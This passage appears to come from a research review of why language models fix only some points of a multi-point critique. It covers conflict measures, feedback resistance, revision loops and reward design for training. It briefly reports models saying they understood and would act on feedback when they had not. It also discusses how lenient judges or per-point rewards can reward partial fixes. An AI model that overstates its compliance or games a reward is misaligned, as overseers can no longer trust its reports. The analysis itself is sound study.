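Suppose an instruction asks for an answer in French and the answer begins with "Bonjour". If the model gives "Bonjour" a probability of 60% with the word "French" in the prompt and 1% without it, the importance of "French" for that token is the difference, 0.59. Repeating this for every pair of tokens would take a lot of computing, so the researchers estimated the values from gradients, which show how sensitive a probability is to small changes in the input. They scaled the results, added them up over the tokens of each constraint and averaged them over the answer. They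 call the result the model's attention to the constraint, but it measures influence on the output and is different from the attention weights that a model computes internally.

They applied the measure to 200 prompts in each of three orders: hardest constraints first, easiest first and mixed. The constraints had the most total influence, and the model satisfied the most of them, when the hardest came first.

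The pattern also held for six of the eight types of constraint, which had their greatest influence when the hardest constraints came first. The exceptions were content constraints, such as adding a postscript, and constraints on how the answer starts or ends. These were also the only two types that the model satisfied less often with the hardest first than with the easiest first. Two types picked at random from the eight would match this pair only 1 time in 28, so the link between influence and success is probably real, at least in this model.

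This result doesn't show that influence causes success, because the researchers measured the instruction's influence on the answer the model wrote. If a model is told to answer in French and does, nearly every word depends on the instruction, whereas an answer in English would have been about as probable without it. Following an instruction therefore produces a high influence score, whatever made the model follow it.

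A constraint's influence on what a model writes doesn't ensure that the model meets it either. Length constraints had the most influence when the hardest constraints came first, but the model met the length constraints barely more often than when the easiest came first.

### Some requests are harder to keep up

If difficulty is the cause, the same kinds of point should go unfixed in draft after draft, wherever they appear in the critique. Vasileva found large differences between kinds of constraint. To compare constraints that start from different success rates, she calculated how much of its original rate each one retained:

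retention = success rate in a list of *k* constraints / success rate when given alone

With each added constraint, the rate at which models met structural constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs, fell by about 7.3% of its original value. The rate for lexical constraints, such as including a particular word, fell by about 3.6%. The ratio of the two declines was 2.0 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.3).

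The next table shows some of the constraints. The last column is a measure that Vasileva calls the comprehension-maintenance gap, in percentage points.

| Constraint | Success rate alone | Average over all lists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% | 20 |
| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% | 20 |
| Every word within a range of lengths | 82% | 47% | 50 |
| No word used twice | 47% | 28% | 50 |
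| Avoid a given letter | 47% | 51% | 49 |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% | 2 |
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% | 10 |

The models always wrote the exact number of paragraphs requested when that was the only constraint, but they failed more often than not when they had to combine it with others. A constraint's success rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how often models will meet it when it is one of several.

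The gap is between two ways of grading the same answer. For each constraint, a program records a pass or fail and a score from 0 to 1 for partial compliance. An answer of 48 words when the target is 50 fails but scores about 0.96.

gap = average score − success rate

For the ban on using a word twice, the average score was 79% and the success rate was 28%, a gap of about 50 points. Vasileva interprets a large gap as a sign that the model understood the constraint but didn't maintain it through the whole response. Success rates tended to fall more steeply as lists grew for constraints with larger gaps. The correlation between the gap and the slope of the decline was −0.58 (95% confidence interval −0.77 to −0.30).

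The data don't fully support the interpretation. Partial compliance doesn't prove that a model understood the rule, because most words in an ordinary essay would fall within a generous range of lengths even if the writer had never seen it. Also, the success rate alone, with a correlation of 0.57, predicted the decline almost as well as the gap did. With only 36 constraints, the difference is too small to show which is the better predictor.

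The ban on using a given letter is a clear exception. It has one of the largest gaps, and Vasileva mentions it among the constraints that degrade fastest, but elsewhere in the paper it is one of three that barely degrade. When models broke this ban, 71% of the violations came in the first fifth of the response, so the models don't seem to be gradually losing track of the rule.

The distinction between one-off and sustained requests is still useful for critiques. A model can correct the year in the canal entry with a single edit, but a word limit or a formal tone depends on everything it writes. If the results for instruction lists carry over, the model should miss the word limit more often as the editor adds other points, but still correct the year. The canal revision only partly fits this pattern, because the model missed the word limit but fixed the tone, which is also a sustained request.

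A point can also be hard to fix because the model lacks the necessary information. In *ARIES* (D'Arcy et al., 2023), GPT-4 wrote edits to scientific papers in response to reviewers' comments. The edits often seemed to address the comments, but they stuck closely to the comments' wording and had fewer technical details than the edits by the papers' authors. For example, if a reviewer asks how a method performs on a second dataset, the authors can run the experiment. A model with only the paper and the comment can at best add a general sentence about the method's performance, which would look like a response without providing the missing result.

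GPT-4 is much less capable than the models of December 2026, and an agent that can run code could now do some of those experiments itself. But a revising model will still lack any fact it can't look up or work out.

### Points that conflict or depend on one another

If conflict is the cause, a model's success in addressing one point should depend on which other points the critique raises, as well as on how many. Elder and colleagues tried to measure this in instruction lists. They define a soft conflict as a pair of instructions that are difficult, but not impossible, to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words and not repeating any word.

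To score a list, they gave the model the same task with each pair of instructions in turn. For each pair, they counted the responses that broke at least one of the two instructions, then added up the counts and divided by the number of instructions in the list.

With Llama 3.3 70B, the average score rose from 0.24 for lists of two to 2.03 for lists of ten. Elder and colleagues take this as evidence that conflicts partly explain why models follow a smaller share of instructions in longer lists. But the score grows with the list even if the pairs are no more troublesome. In a list of *k* instructions, each one has *k* − 1 partners, so

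conflict score = (*k* − 1) × average failure rate per pair

Dividing the published scores by *k* − 1 gives an almost constant failure rate:

| Instructions in the list | Conflict score | Average failure rate per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 24% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 22% |
| 6 | 1.17 | 23% |
| 8 | 1.59 | 23% |
| 10 | 2.03 | 23% |

The score should be expected to rise with list length, because the researchers made the shorter lists by randomly removing instructions from the longer ones. Each instruction in a longer list has more instructions it could conflict with, but the rising score doesn't show that such conflicts cause the failures.

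The score also mixes conflict with difficulty. Suppose a model obeys a ban on commas 60% of the time regardless of what else the prompt says, and always adds a title when asked. The two instructions don't affect each other, but 40% of responses would break at least one of them, and the score would record this as conflict. A better measure would compare the pair with each instruction on its own:

excess conflict = (success rate of A alone × success rate of B alone) − success rate of both together

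In the example, this gives 1 × 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

Lists with higher conflict scores had lower success rates. The correlation was −0.79 for lists of two instructions and −0.37 for lists of ten. The stronger correlation for lists of two is unsurprising, because a list of two has only one pair, so the researchers were comparing two measures of success on the same instructions. For lists of ten, the score accounts for about 14% of the variation in success. Elder and colleagues suggest the score doesn't capture conflicts among three or more instructions, such as limits on the number of words, the number of sentences and the words per sentence.

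Vasileva argues against conflict between constraints as a general explanation. If satisfying one constraint made it harder to satisfy another, answers that passed one would tend to fail the other, producing a negative correlation. Only one of 601 pairs showed a clear negative correlation, and it was small (−0.055). But this test can miss real interference. Suppose an editor's word limit lowers the chance that the model adds a missing fact from 90% to 70%, whether or not the model keeps to the limit. Success on the two points would then be uncorrelated, despite the harm. To detect it, a researcher would have to compare how often the model adds the fact with and without the limit. The test may also understate conflict because Vasileva had already removed many incompatible combinations.

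When two constraints contradict each other, which one models break is fairly predictable. Vasileva wrote 444 prompts that no answer could satisfy, such as one that bans the letter e and requires the word "telephone". When a banned letter conflicted with required words, the models included the words 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. Similarly, they obeyed a ban on digits 91% of the time but never met a conflicting requirement for numbers with a particular sum. This may be more because some constraints are easier to follow than because models rank them as more important, since a single slip breaks a ban on a letter. Either way, if a critique contains two incompatible points, the model may leave the same one unfixed every time.

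A critique's points can also depend on one another without conflicting. *The SIFo Benchmark* (2024) has 800 tasks in which each instruction builds on the previous one's result. In one kind of task, the model changes a short passage three to six times by inserting, replacing or deleting words. In another, it must track passwords and permissions, and a command may be valid only because an earlier one changed the rules. All 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were among the strongest at the time, followed later steps less reliably than earlier ones.

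One early mistake can spoil every later step, so this decline doesn't necessarily mean that the models confused the instructions. Mistakes can also carry over when a model responds to a critique. If the editor asks for the canal's correct opening year and its age, a model that gets the year wrong will probably get the age wrong too, leaving both points unfixed.

### Keeping the original answer

Models sometimes repeat the same answer after receiving a clear correction. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this under nearly ideal conditions in *Feedback Friction*. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, answered questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. It had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but the researchers hid the final answer from the model being tested. That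 model could try again up to ten times.

In one example, a man with 58 golf balls loses 23 and then 2 more. The model calculates that 35 remain after the first loss, but then subtracts 2 from 58. The feedback is to subtract from 35 instead.

Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Even the best models then levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by acting on all the feedback. The shortfall was 15% to 25% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 3% to 8% on a test of graduate-level science.

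The researchers had o4-mini classify the problems that the two Claude models never solved. It attributed between 63% and 100% of these failures to "feedback resistance", where the feedback was clear and accurate but the model didn't incorporate it, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked. But "resistance" here includes inability as well as refusal, so it also covers a model that accepts a correction to a long multiplication and then makes another arithmetic error.

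Confidence seems to matter too. Jiang and colleagues had models answer the same question 50 times and grouped the responses by final answer. They then calculated the semantic entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are:

*H* = −Σ *P*ᵢ log *P*ᵢ

Here *P*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*th group. If the model always gives the same answer, *H* is 0. If it gives two answers equally often, *H* is about 0.69. Low entropy therefore indicates high confidence.

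The models corrected almost none of their wrong answers when entropy was low, but 40% to 80% when it was high. This fits the idea that models keep the answers they are confident in, but the measurement is partly circular. The models gave the 50 answers after seeing the feedback, so a model that kept repeating its mistake would count as confident because it repeated it. A cleaner test would measure confidence before the model saw any feedback.

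Other results are evidence against the simplest versions of the difficulty explanation. Problems that needed more reasoning steps were hardly more likely to remain unsolved, and different models got stuck on different questions. If some questions were too hard, the models should have failed on many of the same ones.

The models' answers also gave no warning. When asked, the models answered that they understood the feedback more than 95% of the time and that they would update their beliefs more than 96% of the time. A model's assurance that it has dealt with every point is therefore weak evidence that it has.

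These questions had a single right answer, so the study doesn't show how models choose among several points. Yen and colleagues describe cases closer to ordinary editing. In the side-job example, GPT-5.2 never declined the off-topic question and changed only a detail that the feedback hadn't questioned. Difficulty is an unlikely explanation, because declining a question takes one sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 declined on its first attempt, and Qwen3.6 Max passed on its third. GPT-5.2 may have prioritized the user's question over its instructions, but the published example doesn't establish why it kept answering.

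In another case, DeepSeek V4 Pro played a strength coach for women. A 20-year-old who played on a men's netball team asked for a chest workout. The model refused, as it should have, but the rubric required it to give the user's gender as the reason. In all five attempts, it cited the netball team instead, changing only the wording between attempts. This may have been a misunderstanding, since the feedback was phrased as questions and the model could reasonably have treated the mention of a men's team as enough.

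The simplest way for a model to keep its answer is to resubmit it unchanged. On the two programming benchmarks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions and 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's were identical to the previous attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted an identical answer. A model could also leave one paragraph of a draft unchanged while revising the rest.

### What does "salient" mean?

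The claim that models fix the most salient point can't be tested until someone defines salience. If a point counts as salient because the model fixed it, the claim is true by definition.

Salience could mean at least three things. A point might stand out in the critique because it is in capitals, repeated or explained at length. It might concern a serious fault, like the wrong date in an encyclopedia entry. Or it might strongly influence what the model writes. A point can be salient in one sense but not another. For example, an editor might spend four sentences on a misplaced comma and only four words on the wrong date.

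Zeng and colleagues' importance score comes closest to measuring influence directly, but it depends on the answer the model wrote, so it isn't independent of success. Mittal's experiments with headings and reminders controlled emphasis independently, although the larger gains came from prompts that also dropped a competing task. Neither study tested the effect of a fault's seriousness. The rubrics that Chen and colleagues used for research reports weight each criterion by importance, so a researcher could check whether agents fix failures on heavily weighted criteria more often than equally hard failures on lightly weighted ones.

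Several readers could also rank the points in a critique before any model revises the draft, and the model could rank them in a separate session. Both rankings would precede the revision, so they could fail to predict which points the model fixes.

### Telling the explanations apart

An experimenter could separate the explanations by choosing one target point and changing its circumstances while keeping its wording the same. The target might be the 40-word limit for the canal entry. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of changes in how often the model fixes it:

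| Change | If the model overlooks the point | If the point is hard | If it conflicts with another point | If the model keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the point alone | Fixed more often | Little change | Fixed more often | Little change |
| Replace a competing point with an unrelated one | Little change | Little change | Fixed more often | Little change |
| Label the point as the most important | Fixed more often | Little change | Perhaps fixed more often, at the other point's expense | Little change |
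| Present the draft as another writer's work | Little change | Little change | Little change | Fixed more often |

The request for missing facts would compete with the word limit, and a spelling correction might serve as the unrelated point. The experimenter would present the draft as another writer's work by putting the same text in a new conversation and attributing it to a colleague.

Suppose the model meets the word limit 90% of the time when it is the only point, 85% when it comes with unrelated points and 60% when one of those is replaced by the request for missing facts. The 40% of revisions that miss the limit in the last case can then be divided up:

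40 = (100 − 90) + (90 − 85) + (85 − 60) = 10 + 5 + 25

Ten percentage points of the failures occur even when the model has nothing else to fix, so they come either from the difficulty of the fix or from the model keeping its own answer. Another five come from having more problems to fix, and 25 come from the conflict between keeping to the limit and adding the missing facts. Presenting the draft as a colleague's would help show how many of the first ten come from the model keeping its own answer.

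About 50 revisions per condition would usually be enough to detect the 25-point difference, but detecting the five-point difference would take about 700. The experiment would also need many drafts and several kinds of target point, because a model may fail to meet a word limit for different reasons than it fails to correct a factual error.

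## What raises the share of problems fixed?

The best-supported way to get more problems fixed is to check each critique point after the revision and send back any that remain unfixed. Lee and colleagues' guided refinement does this, and it produced by far the largest gains of any method covered here. Edit plans, separate reviser models and extra attempts have mostly raised the share of requests met by a few percentage points. Training can help too, but in most of the training experiments, models learn to write better first answers rather than to revise.

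### Edit plans and separate revisers

Chen and colleagues tried two ways to improve their research agents' revisions without retraining the agents. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's feedback into a series of concrete editing steps, which the agent then followed. In the second, Qwen3-30B, a separate model that is good at following instructions, edited the report instead of the agent and searched the web when it needed more information. The researchers reasoned that developers train research agents for long chains of searching, not for careful local edits.

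They tested both methods on two agents and 75 questions, with one request for content per message:

| Agent | Method | Requests met | Break rate | Change in coverage from the draft (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini Deep Research | Feedback only | 91.9% | 29.6% | −3.7 |
| | Edit plan | 93.2% | 16.1% | +2.2 |
| | Separate reviser | 94.6% | 10.7% | +5.1 |
| DR Tulu | Feedback only | 88.0% | 25.6% | +0.6 |
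| | Edit plan | 88.0% | 14.1% | +3.4 |
| | Separate reviser | 92.0% | 9.5% | +5.8 |

The gains in requests met were between zero and three reports out of 75, which could easily be chance. The revisions also did less damage, which was the larger benefit. The edit plan cut the break rate by about 45% and the separate reviser by more than 60%, so revisions by OpenAI's agent went from worse than the draft to better.

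The agents already met about nine in ten requests, so neither method could raise that share much. An edit plan also has little to divide up when the message makes only one request. It might help more with a review that has a dozen comments, where the agent could lose track of some, but this experiment can't show that.

The methods helped less with formatting requests, and reports still lost some content after those revisions. They also didn't solve the citation problem. The share of cited claims supported by their sources was 22 points lower than in the draft after OpenAI's agent revised a report from plain feedback, and 30 points lower after the separate reviser's edits.

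### Repairing a response after it is written

Elder and colleagues call their approach instruction boosting. A model answers a prompt with up to ten instructions, and then a second stage revises the answer to follow more of them. They compared several versions of the second stage:

- Detect and repair: a model acting as judge lists the instructions that the answer broke, and the model rewrites the answer to fix them.
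- Best of five: the model writes five new versions, and the judge picks the one that seems to follow the most instructions.
- Map and reduce: the model writes a separate repair for each broken instruction, then merges the repairs into one answer.

Best of five worked best, raising the share of instructions followed from 66% to 70% for Llama 3.3 70B with ten instructions. Llama's gains were generally smaller on shorter lists, although Mixtral 8x22B gained seven points with only two instructions. Map and reduce used much more computing than detect and repair for a small improvement, so working on each fault in isolation was not worth the extra computing here.

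Judging errors were a large part of the problem. Llama 3.3 70B judged the rewrites itself and was right about 73% of the time. When a program with perfect knowledge of the rules chose among the five rewrites instead, the share of problems fixed rose to 75%, because the model had often written a better version than the one the judge picked.

Even at 75%, the model would complete only about 6% of lists of ten if its failures were independent.

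Choosing the best of five rewrites took slightly more compute than choosing the best of five fresh answers but improved results more, so the draft was worth keeping. When Elder and colleagues added explanations of how the answer had broken each instruction, the results got slightly worse. The instructions in this test already stated exactly what was required, so an explanation had little to add, and the judge's explanations were presumably wrong whenever its verdicts were. The result therefore may not contradict the evidence that explicit critiques work better.

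Vasileva found similarly modest benefits with newer models. Asking a model to correct its own answer, or taking the best of five tries, let it handle one or two more constraints before its rate of meeting them all fell below half. Asking it to plan before writing made no difference. Harada and colleagues found that reasoning models followed more instructions than ordinary ones, and that DeepSeek-R1 went through the instructions one by one in its written reasoning. But reasoning models are also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show that going through the instructions this way caused the improvement.

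How the model revises its answer also matters. Park (2025), in *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, found that when a model rewrote its whole answer after feedback, it often dropped things the earlier answer had got right. Park's method, Re5, grades each constraint separately, gives the model a short summary of each verdict and has it revise only the parts that need changing. A model judge rated Re5's revised answers above the unrevised ones 64% of the time. Park notes that in some earlier work on self-correction, judges preferred the revised answer less than half the time because it read worse, even though it followed more instructions.

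### Reworking the list before sending it

Some faults arise because a model follows one instruction in a way that breaks others. In an example from *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), GPT-5-mini received eight instructions and broke four of them by following another, which was to write its answer in JSON (a strict data format). The paper's remedy is to have a model rewrite the instructions before anyone uses them.

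Rewriting the instructions helped weaker models more. With twenty instructions in their original form, GPT-5-mini followed 20%, a Gemini model 43% and a Claude Sonnet model 60%. Rewriting raised GPT-5-mini's rate by 11.0 percentage points and Gemini's by 3.3. Sonnet's fell by 1.2, which may be chance. A company that uses the same instructions for thousands of queries has to rewrite them only once, but a critique usually applies to a single draft, so each critique would need its own rewrite.

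An editor can also gather points that are scattered over a conversation. Kutomanov describes a 2024 test in which models answered questions about images over up to 20 turns, while as many as six requirements for the form of the answers accumulated. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that the models met by 22.3 points on average. Mittal found a much smaller gain from a general reminder to follow the formatting instructions. The reminder in the 2024 test restated each requirement, so the model no longer had to search the conversation for it.

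In programming, spreading instructions over several turns can help. *SWE-IF* (2025) found that models consistently followed instructions better when they edited their code over several turns than when they tried to satisfy every instruction in one pass. The researchers suggest that models prioritize working code in a single pass, while later turns let them focus on each new instruction. Editing over several turns did not make the code more likely to work. The results are evidence against always sending every instruction together, but the models that edited over several turns also had more passes at the code.

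### Checking each point and resending the rest

These findings can be combined into a loop:

1. Write the critique as separate points, and decide how to tell whether each one is fixed.
2. Have the model revise the draft.
3. Check every point, including those that an earlier revision fixed.
4. Send back the points that fail, and ask the model to leave everything else alone.

The editor repeats the last three steps until every point passes or the rounds run out. Researchers have tested most of the parts, but not always on critiques:

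| Part of the loop | Closest test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the points | Chen and colleagues' edit plan | Whether a plan helps when a critique has several points |
| Checking each point | Elder and colleagues' judge, Park's separate grading | How well the checking works on points that need judgement, such as tone |
| Resending only the failures | Lee and colleagues' guided refinement | Whether it is better to resend the whole list with the failures marked |
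| Leaving the rest alone | Park's selective edits | How much damage this prevents in a long critique |

The third row has the strongest support, since Gemini 2.5 Pro completed far more answers in guided refinement than when it was given the whole checklist without feedback on which items it had failed. But a list with the fixed points ticked off might work just as well, and might also help the model preserve those fixes.

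Points that have already passed still need checking in the third step of the loop, though they are easy to drop by mistake. GPT-5.2's podcast review met two of its four difficult requirements and later failed them again, which a check of only the unmet requirements would have missed.

The checker's accuracy limits how well the loop works. Suppose critiques raise 100 points, the first revisions fix 80 of them, and the checker is right 73% of the time whether or not a point is fixed. It will flag about 15 of the 20 unfixed points and miss the other five, but it will also flag about 22 of the 80 fixed ones. About 60% of the points sent back will therefore need no work, and each unnecessary request could lead to a revision that breaks something. With a checker that is right 96% of the time, only about 14% of the flagged points would be false alarms, and about one unfixed point would be missed.

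It therefore makes sense to use a program for any check that a program can do. Park had the model judge most constraints but used a program to count characters, because models are bad at counting them in long texts. For the canal entry, a program can count the words and search for "Egypt" and "1869", and a person or a model need only judge the tone.

### Training on the best revision

An early method for training on critiques was imitation learning from language feedback, which Scheurer and colleagues tested on summaries of Reddit posts in 2023. A person wrote feedback on a model's summary and the model produced five revisions. The model then answered a yes-or-no question about whether each revision incorporated the feedback. Its score for a revision was

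score = *p*(Yes) / [*p*(Yes) + *p*(No)]

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each answer. The researchers averaged the score over five wordings of the question, kept the revision with the highest average and trained a model on it.

Human evaluators checked how often different summaries dealt with the most important point in the feedback:

| Summary | Dealt with the most important point |
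|---|---|
| Revision written without seeing the feedback | 30.8% |
| Revision written with the feedback, chosen at random | 49.6% |
| Revision written with the feedback, best of five | 57.4% |
| Summary written from scratch by a person | 74.0% |

Choosing among five revisions added about eight points. If each revision had an independent 49.6% chance of success, at least one of the five would succeed 97% of the time, so a perfect judge could have added far more. Revisions of the same summary probably tend to succeed or fail together, which would reduce the possible gain. The judge was also weak. In a separate comparison of overall quality against a random revision, evaluators preferred the judge's choice 56% of the time and the longest revision 65% of the time.

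This experiment provides little evidence about critiques with several points, because the annotators wrote about only the most important shortcoming. The model also learned to produce the improved summary directly from the Reddit post, without seeing a draft or critique. This training improves first drafts but doesn't teach the model to revise. Evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 31% of the time, compared with 27% for a model trained on unrevised summaries.

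### Training a model to revise

Yun and colleagues trained a model to revise summaries using feedback on several qualities at once. They collected summaries from 13 models and automatic feedback on each summary's faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. They then had a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, work out how to revise each summary. They gave it the best of the 13 summaries as a target and told it to question the feedback and to reconsider any edit that improved one quality but worsened another.

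Yun and colleagues kept an example only if the revised summary had no factual errors, scored at least half marks for completeness and conciseness, and improved on the original in all three qualities. Of 29,000 sets of documents, summaries and feedback, 7,700 passed this test and a format check. They put the three kinds of feedback in random order and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting examples.

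With the weaker feedback, the trained model raised the average score by 8.4 points, compared with 6.3 for the same model without the training. To measure the effect of shuffling, the researchers trained another copy on examples whose feedback always came in the same order. The next table shows the published scores with the better feedback, averaged over the four set-ups they used to test the effect of order.

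| Model | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.1 | 60.6 | 84.7 | 76.1 |
| Trained, fixed order | 83.3 | 60.7 | 84.6 | 76.2 |
| Trained, shuffled order | 83.9 | 62.7 | 84.4 | 77.0 |

When the feedback was good, training raised completeness by about two points if the feedback was shuffled, but barely raised it otherwise. This is odd because the model barely reacted to the order of the feedback before training. Perhaps the varied order kept the model from learning a fixed routine, but the difference is small enough that chance variation in training may account for some of it.

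The quality of the training examples evidently mattered more than practice at revising. Yun and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on about 4,000 revisions made without the target summaries or the instructions to question the feedback, and it revised worse than the untrained model. A copy trained on the same number of examples with the more careful reasoning did slightly better than the untrained model.

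### Training on long lists

Other developers have trained models to follow long lists of requirements in a first answer. According to Kutomanov's review, Guo and colleagues began RECAST, a 2025 project, by observing that models struggle with more than ten explicit requirements, while existing training sets contained at most ten per example. They built examples with many more, drawn from real prompts, and training on them improved the models' handling of complex instructions. Vasileva points out that RECAST reports its results for four broad levels of difficulty, so they don't show how the benefit changes with each added requirement.

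AdvancedIF used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. An answer earned the reward only if it met every item in the rubric. This raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 points, according to Kutomanov.

A model that learns to meet every requirement on a list may also learn to fix every point in a critique, since both tasks involve keeping track of many demands on one text. But neither project trained models on drafts with critiques, and revising also requires preserving what the draft got right.

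### What should the reward count?

A model trained by reinforcement learning tends towards whatever earns the reward, so the choice of reward affects whether it learns to stop at a partial correction. Take the editor's four points about the canal entry, and suppose that each fix makes the entry better and breaks nothing. Three possible rewards would score the revisions like this:

| Points fixed | Reward for any improvement | Reward per point | Reward for fixing all |
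|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model earns the first reward just by correcting the year, so training doesn't encourage it to address the word limit too. Park used a rule of this kind to select training data, keeping the 11,686 of 30,000 cases in which the final answer scored higher than the first. An answer could qualify by fixing only one of several faults.

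Rewarding the model only for fixing everything matches the goal, but the model may rarely earn that reward. If it fixes each of four points half the time, independently of the others, it fixes all four in 0.5⁴ = 6% of revisions. Many training methods compare a group of attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if all of them get the same reward. In a group of eight revisions, there is a 60% chance that none is complete and all eight get zero. If any improvement earns the full reward, there is also a 60% chance that all eight get it. With a reward for each point fixed, the eight would almost never tie.

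Sparse rewards are less of a problem for strong models. A model that fixes each point 90% of the time would fix every point in 66% of revisions with four points and 28% of those with twelve. AdvancedIF's results also show that an all-or-nothing reward can work in practice, at least for first answers.

A reward per point has a weakness of its own, which appears when one point is hard and conflicts with the rest. Suppose a cautious model always fixes the year, the missing facts and the tone, and ignores the word limit. A more ambitious one attempts all four. It meets the word limit half the time, but the cutting costs it some of the other fixes, so it manages each of those only 80% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, the average rewards are:

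| Approach | Any improvement | Per point | All fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the word limit | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Attempt all four | 0.996 | 0.725 | 0.256 |

Rewarding each fixed point slightly favours the cautious approach, which never fixes everything, while rewarding only complete revisions favours the ambitious one. Averaging the two rewards would give the cautious approach 0.375 and the ambitious one 0.49, so a mixed reward could encourage complete revisions while still giving the model something to learn from when it fixes only some of the problems. The mixed reward would also need a penalty for damage to the rest of the draft, since none of these rewards counts anything the critique didn't mention.

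The filter that Yun and colleagues used falls between these options. It rejects a revision that improves only two of the three qualities, but it can accept one that raises the number of key facts from four out of ten to five, even if the feedback listed all six missing facts. None of these training studies compares the three rewards on critiques that raise several points.

All three rewards also depend on counting the fixes correctly. On lists of ten instructions, Harada and colleagues' judge model accepted about three times as many answers as actually followed all ten, so at least two-thirds of the answers it accepted were incomplete. If a judge that lenient gave out the reward for fixing everything, most of the rewards would go to partial corrections.
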